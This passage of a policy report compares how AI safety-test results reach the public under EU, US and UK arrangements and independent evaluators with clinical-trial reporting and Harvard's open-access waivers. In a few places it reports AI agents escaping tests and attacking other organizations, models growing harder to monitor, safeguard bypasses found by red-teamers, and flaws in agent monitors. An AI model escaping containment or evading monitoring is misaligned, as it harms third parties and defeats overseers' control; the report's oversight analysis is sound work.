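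The training-content summary is mandatory, yet more than 30 companies had not published one a year after the duty began. Some may not have been late, because the Act gives developers of models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office could easily identify these companies because the summaries are meant to be public, and outsiders could do the same check. Outsiders cannot do this for Model Reports, because they cannot tell whether a developer never filed a report or the AI Office is holding it in confidence.

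In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organizations. It later sent follow-up questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

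A developer must submit a Model Report only when it puts a model on the market, so OpenAI did not have to submit one for a model it was still testing internally. The Act also has exemptions for research. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* gives a possible counterargument, that the incidents were failures of risk assessment during internal research.

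Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. No fine or formal decision under these powers was publicly known by then.

A decision could take years, and by then the company may have replaced the model several times. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years. The draft would also let companies see the Commission's file only through outside advisers, so the public is unlikely to see much of it.

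### The case for deposit, and who checks the regulator

Filing reports privately with the regulator works best for details that officials need and attackers could use. Randomly sampled outputs from a biological weapons test can help officials judge the test's quality, but developers should not publish them. The same applies to prompts that bypassed a model's safeguards. A Model Report can include such material, while a public report has to omit it or describe it vaguely.

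Developers may also be more candid in full reports to the regulator, because they have less to fear from a document that their competitors and critics will not see. Lawyers who read the California nonprofits' draft complaint, which uses companies' own disclosures against them, may advise their clients to say less in public.

This arrangement depends on the regulator keeping the full reports confidential. The Code places Model Reports under Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. Anyone in the EU can request documents from the Commission under its general access rules, but the Commission may withhold them to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. Journalists and researchers are therefore unlikely to get full Model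 Reports this way.

Because the public sees only summaries, outsiders cannot check the regulator's work. They do not know whether officials read a report closely, asked for more samples or accepted a weak claim that a model was similarly safe. They cannot tell a strict regulator whose companies all comply from one that never opens the reports. The Midas Project based its complaint against OpenAI on public documents. If the evidence had been only in a Model Report, the AI Office would have had to find the problem itself.

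President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could increase tensions with the United States. If the Commission dropped a case, outsiders could not tell whether the evidence was weak or the Commission had given in to political pressure.

The AI Office also has limited means of checking what companies tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, with supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, say that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results, Uuk reports. The Commission is building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on developers' claims, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Verdict's *EC begins enforcement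 of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, which also has a confidential tool for whistleblowers.

The Code gives outsiders one way to learn more. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators may publish their findings, and a signatory that objects can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. But the developer sets the criteria for choosing the evaluators, and it does not have to give them access if it has judged the model similarly safe or safer.

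The AI Office could make its own work easier to check without revealing test results. It could publish how many Model Reports it has received, how many arrived late, and how many models their developers have declared similarly safe or safer. Neither the Act nor the Code requires it to publish these figures.

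## Results held by government institutes and outside evaluators

The European AI Office gets most of its results from developers. Government institutes in the United States and Britain, and independent evaluators such as METR, run their own tests, often on unreleased models. None of the laws covered so far requires these testers to publish what they find.

### The reporting duty of 2023

The US government first tried to obtain safety results by requiring companies to report them. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the Commerce Department their safety-test results. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, noted that companies did not yet have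 to follow a common standard for the tests. Officials might therefore have been unable to compare results from different companies.

In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. Developers would have had to report to it any training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted, and answer its questions about safety tests. Neither the order nor the proposed rule required anyone to publish anything.

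Trump revoked Biden's order within a week of returning to office in January 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The department had not finalized the rule by then. The public lost no access to results, but the government lost its legal claim to them and had to rely on agreements that companies could refuse.

### What the US centre tests and what it publishes

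Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first such agreements in August 2024. The agreements gave the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024) says in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements are not legally binding.

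The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, the government had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. The tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that remained unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI therefore probably holds many of the pre-mitigation results that Bowen and colleagues found missing from public reports.

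NIST's announcement covers classified testing and the sharing of information within government but does not mention publication. We have not verified whether the agreements let a developer review, delay or block a report.

The full reports published so far are mostly about Chinese models. The American and British institutes published joint evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. CAISI later published evaluations of DeepSeek models (in 2025), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026. Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, according to NIST. Each time, CAISI concluded that the Chinese model trailed the best American ones. The gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

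One innocent explanation for this pattern is that CAISI needs an American developer's cooperation to test a model before release, and the developer could withdraw that cooperation after an embarrassing report. CAISI needed nobody's permission to test Kimi K2 Thinking, because it is an open-weight model. But the selection also suits a government that wants to show an American lead, and readers get few comparable reports on the dangers of American models. If the two joint reports from 2024 are among the 40-plus evaluations, they make up less than 5% of them. It is unverified whether any others have been published in full. For unpublished evaluations, the public depends on what developers choose to disclose, as OpenAI did briefly in its GPT-5.5 system card.

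NIST had withheld results before. In October 2024, about 40 researchers in an exercise run by NIST and the company Humane Intelligence found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* recounts *WIRED*'s reporting that NIST never published the finished report because it wanted to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The sources were anonymous, and NIST declined to comment. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been very difficult under Biden too.

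### The halt to publication in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. They must also create a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not mention CAISI or restrict what CAISI publishes.

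The restriction came from a separate instruction. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a syndicated *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI could continue testing internally.

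The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, but later reporting supports its account. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, November 2026) states that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress began asking why. By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about it.

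Officials had reportedly described the halt as temporary. The administration finished the testing framework by the start of August, but the centre had not resumed publication three months later. Other parts of the order may still have been incomplete, but nobody has announced an end date for the halt.

There is good reason to classify some of this work. As Tech Policy Press acknowledges, adversaries could use a published cyber benchmark to work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. But the reported halt applies to CAISI's model assessments in general, and a summary of a biology test, or of a Chinese model's mathematical ability, would not reveal that information.

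The framework is also confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release results, or even disclose that a review took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose to announce that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the framework under freedom-of-information law. In September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". In November the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Test results would probably be harder to obtain, since American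 law exempts classified information and trade secrets from disclosure.

The government has also restricted customers' access to models without publishing its evidence. In 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified account of its policy, with a classified annex if necessary. They warned that a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models.

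CAISI seems to have tested the restricted model days before it went offline, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Without seeing the results, outsiders cannot judge whether the government overreacted or ignored its own testers.

### The UK institute's results

Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on voluntary access and has no direct regulatory powers. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists independent verification of companies' claims as one benefit of its work. By then the institute had reported results for four large language models, but it identified them by colour instead of by name. Readers could learn what models of that generation could do, but they couldn't use the results to check a particular company's claims.

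Some of the British institute's 2026 findings appear in the developers' own documents, under the models' real names. Transformer found multiple vulnerabilities credited to the institute in both OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable. Neither card listed any from CAISI.

The American halt on publication cannot fully explain this difference. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so it may find more. OpenAI also published very little about CAISI's work on GPT-5.5 in April, before the halt began.

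These cards are an imperfect substitute for the institute's own reports, because the developer writes them and can decide which findings to describe and how prominently. It is unverified whether developers can also review, delay or block the institute's own publications. Even without a formal veto, they have some influence, because the institute needs their permission to test the next model before release.

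### METR's reviews and embedded assessments

METR negotiates its access with each company. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval before publication, and that this was not true of the other reports on its website. Readers therefore knew that OpenAI could have blocked the report, but not whether it had asked for changes.

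*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) studies arrangements that give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The assessment found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

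The second assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. METR published accounts of both assessments, but it is unverified whether either company could have blocked publication.

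Charnock and colleagues set out four options for public disclosure. The examples in the last column come from testing of all kinds, not only embedded assessments.

| Option | What readers learn | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, including whether a review took place | Reviews under the White House framework that no company mentions |
| A statement that the review occurred | Who tested what, but not what they found | Altman's announcement about Astra |
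| A summary report | The main conclusions | CAISI's findings on GPT-5.5, as OpenAI summarized them |
| A detailed report | The findings, the evidence and its limits | CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, covering the scope of the assessment, the findings and evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would then publish its plan for responding.

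Giving evaluators more access can make their results harder to publish. Evaluators inside a company see more trade secrets than those who test a model from outside, including some unrelated to their task. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could supervise evaluators, limit what they take off the premises and restrict where they work next. These precautions make it safer to let evaluators in, but they could also prevent the evidence for a finding from leaving the company.

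Developers may also worry that evaluators will discover misconduct and expose them to legal action. California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes that worry realistic. An evaluator that insists on publishing everything might therefore get less access than one that promises to keep its findings confidential.

Under the proposed compromise, the developer would see each report before publication and have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also tell readers whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. Illinois's audit law, by contrast, leaves the developer to redact and publish the auditor's report.

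A quarterly schedule would also let anyone notice if a report due in March had not appeared. Currently, nobody outside government knows when to expect a result from CAISI.

The arrangement also depends on the developer's continued consent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and Altman has promised employee-like access at OpenAI. But no law requires this, and the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. Charnock and colleagues want the two sides to agree on access, independence and legal protections in advance. That agreement would protect an unfavourable report only if it also let the evaluator publish it after the developer had ended the arrangement.

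## Clinical trial results: a publication duty with extensions and waivers

The AI laws are too new to show how a publication duty with exceptions works over many years, but clinical trials have a longer record. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Sponsors must register a trial long before its results are due, so researchers can count the missing results as well as the published ones.

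The law was a response to selective publication. *The TrialsTracker*, which introduced a tool for finding unreported trials, cites a systematic review that found about half of trials never had their results published. An earlier review found that studies with negative or inconclusive results were twice as likely to stay unpublished. Doctors who rely on the published half may therefore think a treatment works better than it does.

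### What sponsors must post

Congress created the duty in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, but sponsors and researchers disagreed for years about which trials it covered. NIH's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), known as the final rule, settled most of these disagreements and took effect in January 2017.

The duty covers trials that assign people to a treatment, have a link to the United States and test a product regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It excludes Phase 1 drug trials, which are small early safety tests, and small feasibility studies of devices. National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) notes that the duty applies whether or not the FDA approves the product.

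For a covered trial, the process works like this:

1. The sponsor registers the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The entry includes the outcomes the trial will measure and the date it should finish.
2. The trial reaches its primary completion date when the last participant has the final visit at which researchers measure the main outcome.
3. The sponsor submits results within one year of that date.
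4. The National Library of Medicine, part of NIH, checks the quality of the submission.

Sponsors report results in a standard set of tables. *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial* (Gottfried, 2026) lists what they cover: how many participants entered and left the trial, who they were, the primary and secondary outcomes with any appropriate statistical tests, and the harms participants suffered. Sponsors must also supply the full protocol and the statistical analysis plan, according to Relias Media's *Highlights from Final Rule on Clinical Trial Results Submissions*. Readers can use these documents to check whether the sponsor reported the outcomes it had planned to measure.

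The rule does not regulate how sponsors design or run trials, so a sponsor can run a badly designed trial and still comply by reporting it properly, much as a developer with a weak safety evaluation can comply with SB 53.

### Delays, extensions and waivers

A sponsor has three lawful ways to miss the one-year deadline.

| Exception | Grounds | Who decides | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of delay | The FDA has not yet approved the product, or the new use under study | The sponsor certifies that the trial qualifies | 666 trials in September 2019, possibly including some extensions |
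| Extension for good cause | The sponsor has a good reason for needing more time | NIH | Unverified |
| Waiver | Extraordinary circumstances | The Secretary of Health and Human Services | Unverified |

A certification lets a company delay publishing trial results while it is still developing a product and does not want competitors to see its data. The delay lasts up to two years, or until the FDA approves the product, if that happens sooner. Like a certification, an extension postpones the deadline but does not remove the duty to publish.

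A waiver can remove the duty altogether, but it is much harder to get. The rule, as published on FindLaw, requires the sponsor to describe the extraordinary circumstances and explain why a waiver would be consistent with protecting public health or in the interest of national security. A sponsor can appeal a refusal. If it doesn't, it must submit the results by the original deadline or within 30 days of the refusal, whichever is later. The 2007 Act also requires the Secretary to notify Congress of each waiver and explain it.

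These exceptions are much stricter than those in the AI laws. The waiver requires supporting evidence and an authority's approval, and the certification expires. California's redaction clause requires no approval and has no end date.

### Four in ten on time

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre published the first study of compliance with the final rule, *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, in *The Lancet* in 2020. They downloaded all 316,342 trials in the registry as of 16 September 2019 and wrote software that applied the rule's criteria to each entry. They removed 294,817 trials that the rule did not cover, 16,650 that were not yet due, and the 666 with certificates of delay.

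That left 4,209 trials with results due. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%) and late for another 964, which brought the share with any results to 63.8%. The remaining 1,523 had none. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018.

The software may have misclassified some trials. About 79% of the 4,209 began before 2017, when the registry did not yet collect all the information needed to tell whether the duty applied. For these, DeVito and colleagues used official criteria for trials that are "probably" covered. They left out doubtful cases, including trials whose status depended on information the registry keeps confidential. But in its reply to a petition for stricter enforcement, the FDA (2024) maintains that no algorithm can reliably identify covered trials, and that its staff have to check non-public documents by hand.

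Such errors are unlikely to change the overall finding. For the true on-time rate to be 80%, more than 2,000 of the 2,487 trials with late or missing results would have to fall outside the rule.

It is harder to say whether the final rule improved reporting. A 2012 study found that 22% of trials had reported results, and a 2015 study found that 13.4% had reported within a year and 38.3% had reported at all. These figures are much lower than those for 2019, but DeVito and colleagues point out that both studies mistakenly included trials the law did not cover.

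A similar European rule required results of medicine trials to be reported within 12 months of completion. In a 2018 *BMJ* study, Goldacre, DeVito and others put compliance at 49.5%. The American result was therefore not peculiar to US law or to one registry.

### Formal exceptions and silence

The 4,209 due trials exclude 666 with certified delays. Adding those back gives 4,875 covered trials whose first deadline had passed. Their outcomes show how much of the shortfall in reporting came from formal exceptions.

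| Outcome by September 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results on time | 1,722 | 35% |
| Certified delay | 666 | 14% |
| Results late, with no certificate | 964 | 20% |
| No results and no certificate | 1,523 | 31% |

Of the 3,153 trials without results at the one-year mark, 21% had a certified delay, and the sponsors of the other 79% had missed the deadline. If Congress had abolished certified delays, and the sponsors who used them had then reported on time as often as the rest, the share of trials reported on time would have risen from 35% to 41%. It would have risen to 86% if Congress had kept the delays and every other sponsor had met the deadline.

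The software would have counted a trial as unreported if its waiver did not appear in the registry data. But sponsors can get a waiver only in extraordinary circumstances, so waivers probably explain few of the 1,523 missing results.

The table omits two other ways a result can be lost, redaction and thin reporting, because DeVito and colleagues did not measure them. The standard tables leave little room for redaction, though sponsors may remove trade secrets from the protocol and the analysis plan.

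Scope exemptions can leave far more results unpublished than certified delays do. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 university trials that had finished more than 395 days earlier and had no results on the registry. Only four were breaking the US law, and no British or EU law required results for the other 1,464. Four may be an undercount, because the tracking software did not account for a February 2020 US court ruling that the duty also covered trials from 2007 to 2017. Even so, the universities probably broke no law in most of these cases. Outsiders could tell that results were missing only because the universities had registered trials whose results they did not have to post.

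Trial results missing from the registry are sometimes published elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, including some with no legal duty to report. Of these, 46% had results on the registry and 69% had results in a journal article. Counting every form of publication, 58% had reported within two years and 81% within five. Many results came out well after the one-year deadline that the law sets for covered trials.

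### How registration exposes missing results

DeVito and colleagues could name late sponsors because the registry recorded which trials existed, whether the rule covered them, and when they ended. Their website repeats the calculation every day, adding a year to each covered trial's completion date, checking for results, and listing each overdue trial with its sponsor.

A sponsor is legally responsible for its own trial record, so DeVito and colleagues consider it in breach if it enters a wrong completion date that makes it appear late, even if it is not.

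Registration also has gaps. Sponsors have 21 days after the first enrolment to register, so an entry can appear after the trial has started, though usually well before anyone knows the result. Some sponsors register later or work under looser rules. In the California study, only 64% of trials were registered before they began. If nobody registers a trial, the tracking software cannot detect it, and its missing results do not count against the compliance rate.

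### Why sponsors with many trials reported more

Large sponsors did far better than small ones at reporting results. DeVito and colleagues divided sponsors into four groups by how many trials they had registered. After adjusting for other differences, such as the type of sponsor and the phase of the trial, they found that the odds that a trial had results were 17 times as high in the group with the most trials as in the group with the fewest. The ratio between the probabilities is smaller. If small sponsors reported half their trials (odds of one to one), odds of 17 to one would mean that large sponsors reported about 94%.

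DeVito and colleagues suggest that experience and strong internal procedures help sponsors report results. However few trials a sponsor runs, somebody has to learn the registry's format, track the deadlines and get clean data from the people who ran the trial. A company with hundreds of trials can hire staff for this, but a doctor who runs one trial has to do it alone, often after the grant has ended. Most of the common failures listed by National Law Review are administrative, such as losing track of closing dates, finishing data cleaning late or coordinating badly with research sites. A news item from the University of Oxford recommends dedicated staff and a senior "transparency officer" who helps researchers report on time.

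The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for company sponsors as for universities and other non-government sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, 31.4%. Universities and government agencies usually have less commercial reason than companies to hide a disappointing drug trial, so these results suggest that much of the late or missing reporting came from neglect.

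Some of the failure to report may still have been deliberate. Companies' overdue trials were more likely than other overdue trials to remain unreported. Companies may report the trials they intend to publish by the deadline, so that the overdue ones are mostly those they do not want to publish. The data cannot confirm this, because nobody outside the companies knows what those trials found.

### Ten warnings and no recorded fines

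The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day for each trial, a limit that inflation adjustments had raised to $12,103 by 2019. DeVito and colleagues estimate that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion by September 2019. They found no public record of enforcement action under the final rule.

The FDA first sends a Pre-Notice, which asks the sponsor to correct the problem. If the sponsor does not, the FDA can issue a Notice of Noncompliance, and the sponsor then has 30 days before it may face a fine. The FDA issued the first such notice in April 2021, more than three years after the first results came due under the final rule. By July 2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight notices, none with a fine. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more letters from October, to Duchesnay and Addex.

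In its 2024 reply, the FDA said it prefers voluntary compliance because it has to prove each violation, the sponsor has a right to a hearing and appeals, and the staff who would prepare the case also have other safety work. The agency added that more than 430 inspections had found few violations. That is hard to reconcile with an on-time rate of 41%, unless the sponsors it inspects are unusually careful.

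The petition came from the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), which wanted at least 250 Pre-Notices a year. The FDA refused to commit to a number, though it called Pre-Notices "very effective". If so, sending more would have been an easy way to get more results. UAEM says the few formal Notices of Noncompliance have been highly successful in getting sponsors to comply. The FDA did grant one request, and in December 2023 it published all the Pre-Notices it had sent.

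The FDA acted on a larger scale in March 2026, when it sent reminders, a step short of formal notices, to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Two weeks later, the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the publication duty had no results on the registry. The number of sponsors that responded is unverified.

The comparable share in 2019 was 36.2%, so reporting may have improved. But the FDA selected its trials differently and did not give an on-time rate. The share of trials with no results can also fall because sponsors eventually report old trials, even if they don't report new ones any faster.

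Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". The older reviews of publication bias make the accusation plausible for some trials. The 29.6% figure alone does not support it, because it includes universities and does not show whether the missing results were good or bad.

Sponsors seem to do better when the FDA asks for a particular study. The agency often approves a drug on condition that the company carries out further studies, or accepts the company's promise to do so. RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 news report on research in *JAMA Network Open*, says companies completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them and published the vast majority of the results. The comparison is loose because the publication figure counts results published anywhere and the report's summary mentions no deadline. Still,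 the FDA has a list of these studies and continuing power over the product, both of which it lacks for many university trials.

### The quality of posted results

Studies of posted results are more encouraging than the compliance figures. DeVito and colleagues cite three, published between 2013 and 2015, that compared registry entries with journal articles on the same trials, including one that looked specifically at serious harms. They conclude that registry results are generally of high quality and in many respects more complete than the articles. Other studies they cite found that the registry is often the only place where a trial's results appear.

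The registry's standard format is a likely reason. A journal article can leave out a disappointing secondary outcome or compress the harms into a sentence, while the registry has a table for each. But the comparison covers only trials that had both a registry entry and an article, and sponsors who report in both places may be more careful than the rest. All three studies also predate the final rule.

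The FDA is more cautious about what readers can do with the tables. It said in 2024 that it is generally impossible to judge a product's safety or effectiveness from one trial's registry entry alone, because companies give the agency far more data when they seek approval. As under the EU Code, the regulator receives the full record and the public gets a summary. Unlike the Code's summary, the registry's has fixed contents, so a reader can see when a part is missing.

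### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI evaluations lack the advance registration that made these studies possible. No state AI law requires a developer to announce a test before running it. If a developer runs ten tests of biological capability and mentions seven, outsiders have no list to compare with the report, so they can't calculate a publication rate the way DeVito and colleagues did for trials. Proposed registries of AI evaluations are meant to fix this.

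A registry of AI evaluations would be harder to design than one for clinical trials. A trial has a protocol, a fixed group of participants and a last visit. A developer can rerun an evaluation in an afternoon with different prompts or a newer version of the model, and it may be unclear which run should count. Registering every run would produce a huge number of entries, while registering only the important ones would let the developer choose them. The release date could stand in for the completion date, as it does in SB 53, but only for models that the developer releases. A year's grace would be too long, because the model might no longer be in use by then.

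The standard tables would transfer more easily to AI evaluations. The checklist by McCaslin and colleagues already covers much of the same information, and it could help even if imperfect. A fixed field for whether safeguards were on or off would have prevented much of the confusion that Bowen and colleagues found in system cards.

The compliance rate for trials should not carry over to AI. The trial rule applies to thousands of sponsors, many of them small, and much of the failure to report came from people with no staff for it. The AI laws mainly bind a handful of rich companies that already write long system cards. If one of them publishes nothing, it is unlikely to have forgotten. A regulator can also watch five companies much more easily than 2,200, so weak enforcement would be harder to excuse.

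The maximum fine is a poor guide to enforcement in either field. A trial sponsor that fails to report results for a year could in theory owe $3.65 million, more than three times California's maximum for a single violation under SB 53, but there is no recorded FDA fine for this failure.

AI developers also have a better reason than trial sponsors to withhold details. The results of a blood-pressure trial cannot help anyone build a weapon, so a very narrow national security waiver could be enough for the trial rule. An equally narrow waiver for AI would lead developers to publish dangerous material or write vaguer reports.

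The certification of delay is the exception most worth copying. It lets a company keep results private while a product is in development, a position roughly like that of an AI model used only inside the company that built it. Under SB 53, assessments of such a model can stay confidential indefinitely, whereas the sponsor of an unapproved drug must publish within two years of certifying the delay, even if the drug never reaches the market.

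## Open-access deposit rules with a waiver

The clinical trial rule reserves its waiver for extraordinary circumstances, while Harvard University gives one to any professor who spends 30 seconds on a web form. Harvard is therefore a good place to test whether easy waivers are enough to ruin a publication duty.

Harvard's rule concerns open access, which means putting research articles online for anyone to read free. Authors usually sign over most of their rights to a journal, which may then charge readers and forbid free copies. In February 2008 Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences voted unanimously to make sharing the default, and the university's other eight schools had adopted equivalent policies by 2014. Peter Suber, who in 2013 became director of the Harvard office that ran the policies, reports in *Harvard-style rights-retention open-access policies* that more than 90 university policies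 worldwide now follow the same model.

### How the licence and the waiver work

1. Each professor grants Harvard a licence to share the scholarly articles they write while at the university. It is nonexclusive, so the author can still make agreements with others. It takes effect as soon as copyright in the article exists, before the author signs a contract with a journal.
2. Harvard grants the same rights back to the author, who can then reuse the article even after transferring the copyright to the journal.
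3. By the date of publication, the author sends Harvard the accepted manuscript, which is the text after peer review but before the journal's own editing.
4. Harvard puts the manuscript in its online repository, DASH, where anybody can read it.
5. An author who doesn't want Harvard to share a particular article can get a waiver of the licence for it.

Stuart Shieber, the Harvard computer scientist who proposed the policy, later wrote an annotated template for other universities, *A Model Open-Access Policy* (Shieber, 2015). His notes explain that each professor "grants" the licence, rather than the weaker "shall grant", so that the vote itself creates the licence without further action by the author. Similarly, the university "will" rather than "may" waive the licence.

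The original 2008 text asked for a written request "explaining the need" (quoted in Brand, 2012, *Beyond mandate and repository, toward sustainable faculty self-archiving*). But Shieber said at the time that the dean would grant every request, according to a news report quoted by Suber (2008). The explanation was a formality, since nobody could reject it.

Each waiver covers one article, and Harvard does not offer standing waivers. The waiver lifts only the licence, so Harvard still wants the manuscript, which it keeps as a closed file and can open later if it gets permission. The University of California's version, quoted by AASHE (2021), also lets an author delay access for a set period instead of waiving the licence.

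### Why Harvard asks for no reasons

Shieber calls the unconditional waiver perhaps the most important part of the policy. It addressed professors' worries about academic freedom, about junior colleagues who needed a particular journal to accept their work, and about compulsion in general. He also doubts that a stricter rule would hold in practice, because a determined professor would demand an exception and the university would probably give in after a damaging argument. He thinks it better to offer the "safety valve" in advance.

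Suber gives a more practical reason in *Author rights and the Harvard open access policies* (2021). Some journals refuse to publish an article if a free copy exists elsewhere, and the waiver lets authors keep publishing in them.

Both men relied on people's tendency to stick with a default. *Clarifying the Harvard policies* (Shieber, 2011) compares the policy to organ donation and workplace pensions, where far more people take part if they have to opt out than if they have to opt in.

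That post was a reply to Matt Welsh, a former colleague, who had argued that the waiver helped the wrong people. Once publishers learned that Harvard granted every request, Welsh wrote, they could tell authors to get one. Shieber answered that fewer than a handful of publishers systematically required waivers, although a single journal accounted for over a third of the waivers Harvard had issued. The University of California wrote to about 200 publishers about its policy, and very few have asked authors for waivers, according to the UC Office of Scholarly Communication.

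Welsh's argument still matters for AI. If a developer can easily claim a waiver, anyone with power over the developer, such as a government agency that buys its model, can easily get it to claim one.

### Few waivers and many missing articles

Suber writes that when the policy was new, nobody knew whether authors would waive the licence for a few articles or for as many as 80%. They waived it for very few. But the licence only gives the university permission to share an article. The university still needs a copy, and it gets copies of far fewer articles than it has permission to share.

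| University | Articles with a waiver | Deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Perhaps 5% in Arts and Sciences (2011 estimate); below 5% in 2021 and 2024 | Over half of Arts and Sciences faculty had deposited at least one work by August 2011; share of articles unverified |
| MIT | 1.5% (reported in 2011); below 5% in 2021 and 2024 | 43% of articles in 2015, 44% in 2016, 46% in 2017 |
| University of California | Below 5% in 2021 and 2024 | "Low" in the pilot phase; share of articles unverified |

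MIT has the clearest figures. By the end of July 2015, its repository held 17,400 articles under the policy, or 43% of those its faculty had published since adopting it in 2009 (Price, 2015, in *Milestones*). That implies that faculty had published about 40,500 articles, of which about 23,000 were missing from the repository. A waiver rate of 1.5% would account for about 600 of the missing articles, and a rate of 5% for about 2,000. Waivers therefore explain less than a tenth of the missing articles, and authors or librarians never deposited the rest.

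The rate rose slowly, to 46% two years later, according to MIT Libraries. But that figure covers every article since 2009, so it understates progress on recent work. If the gain between 2016 and 2017 came entirely from new articles, MIT collected roughly 60% of that year's output.

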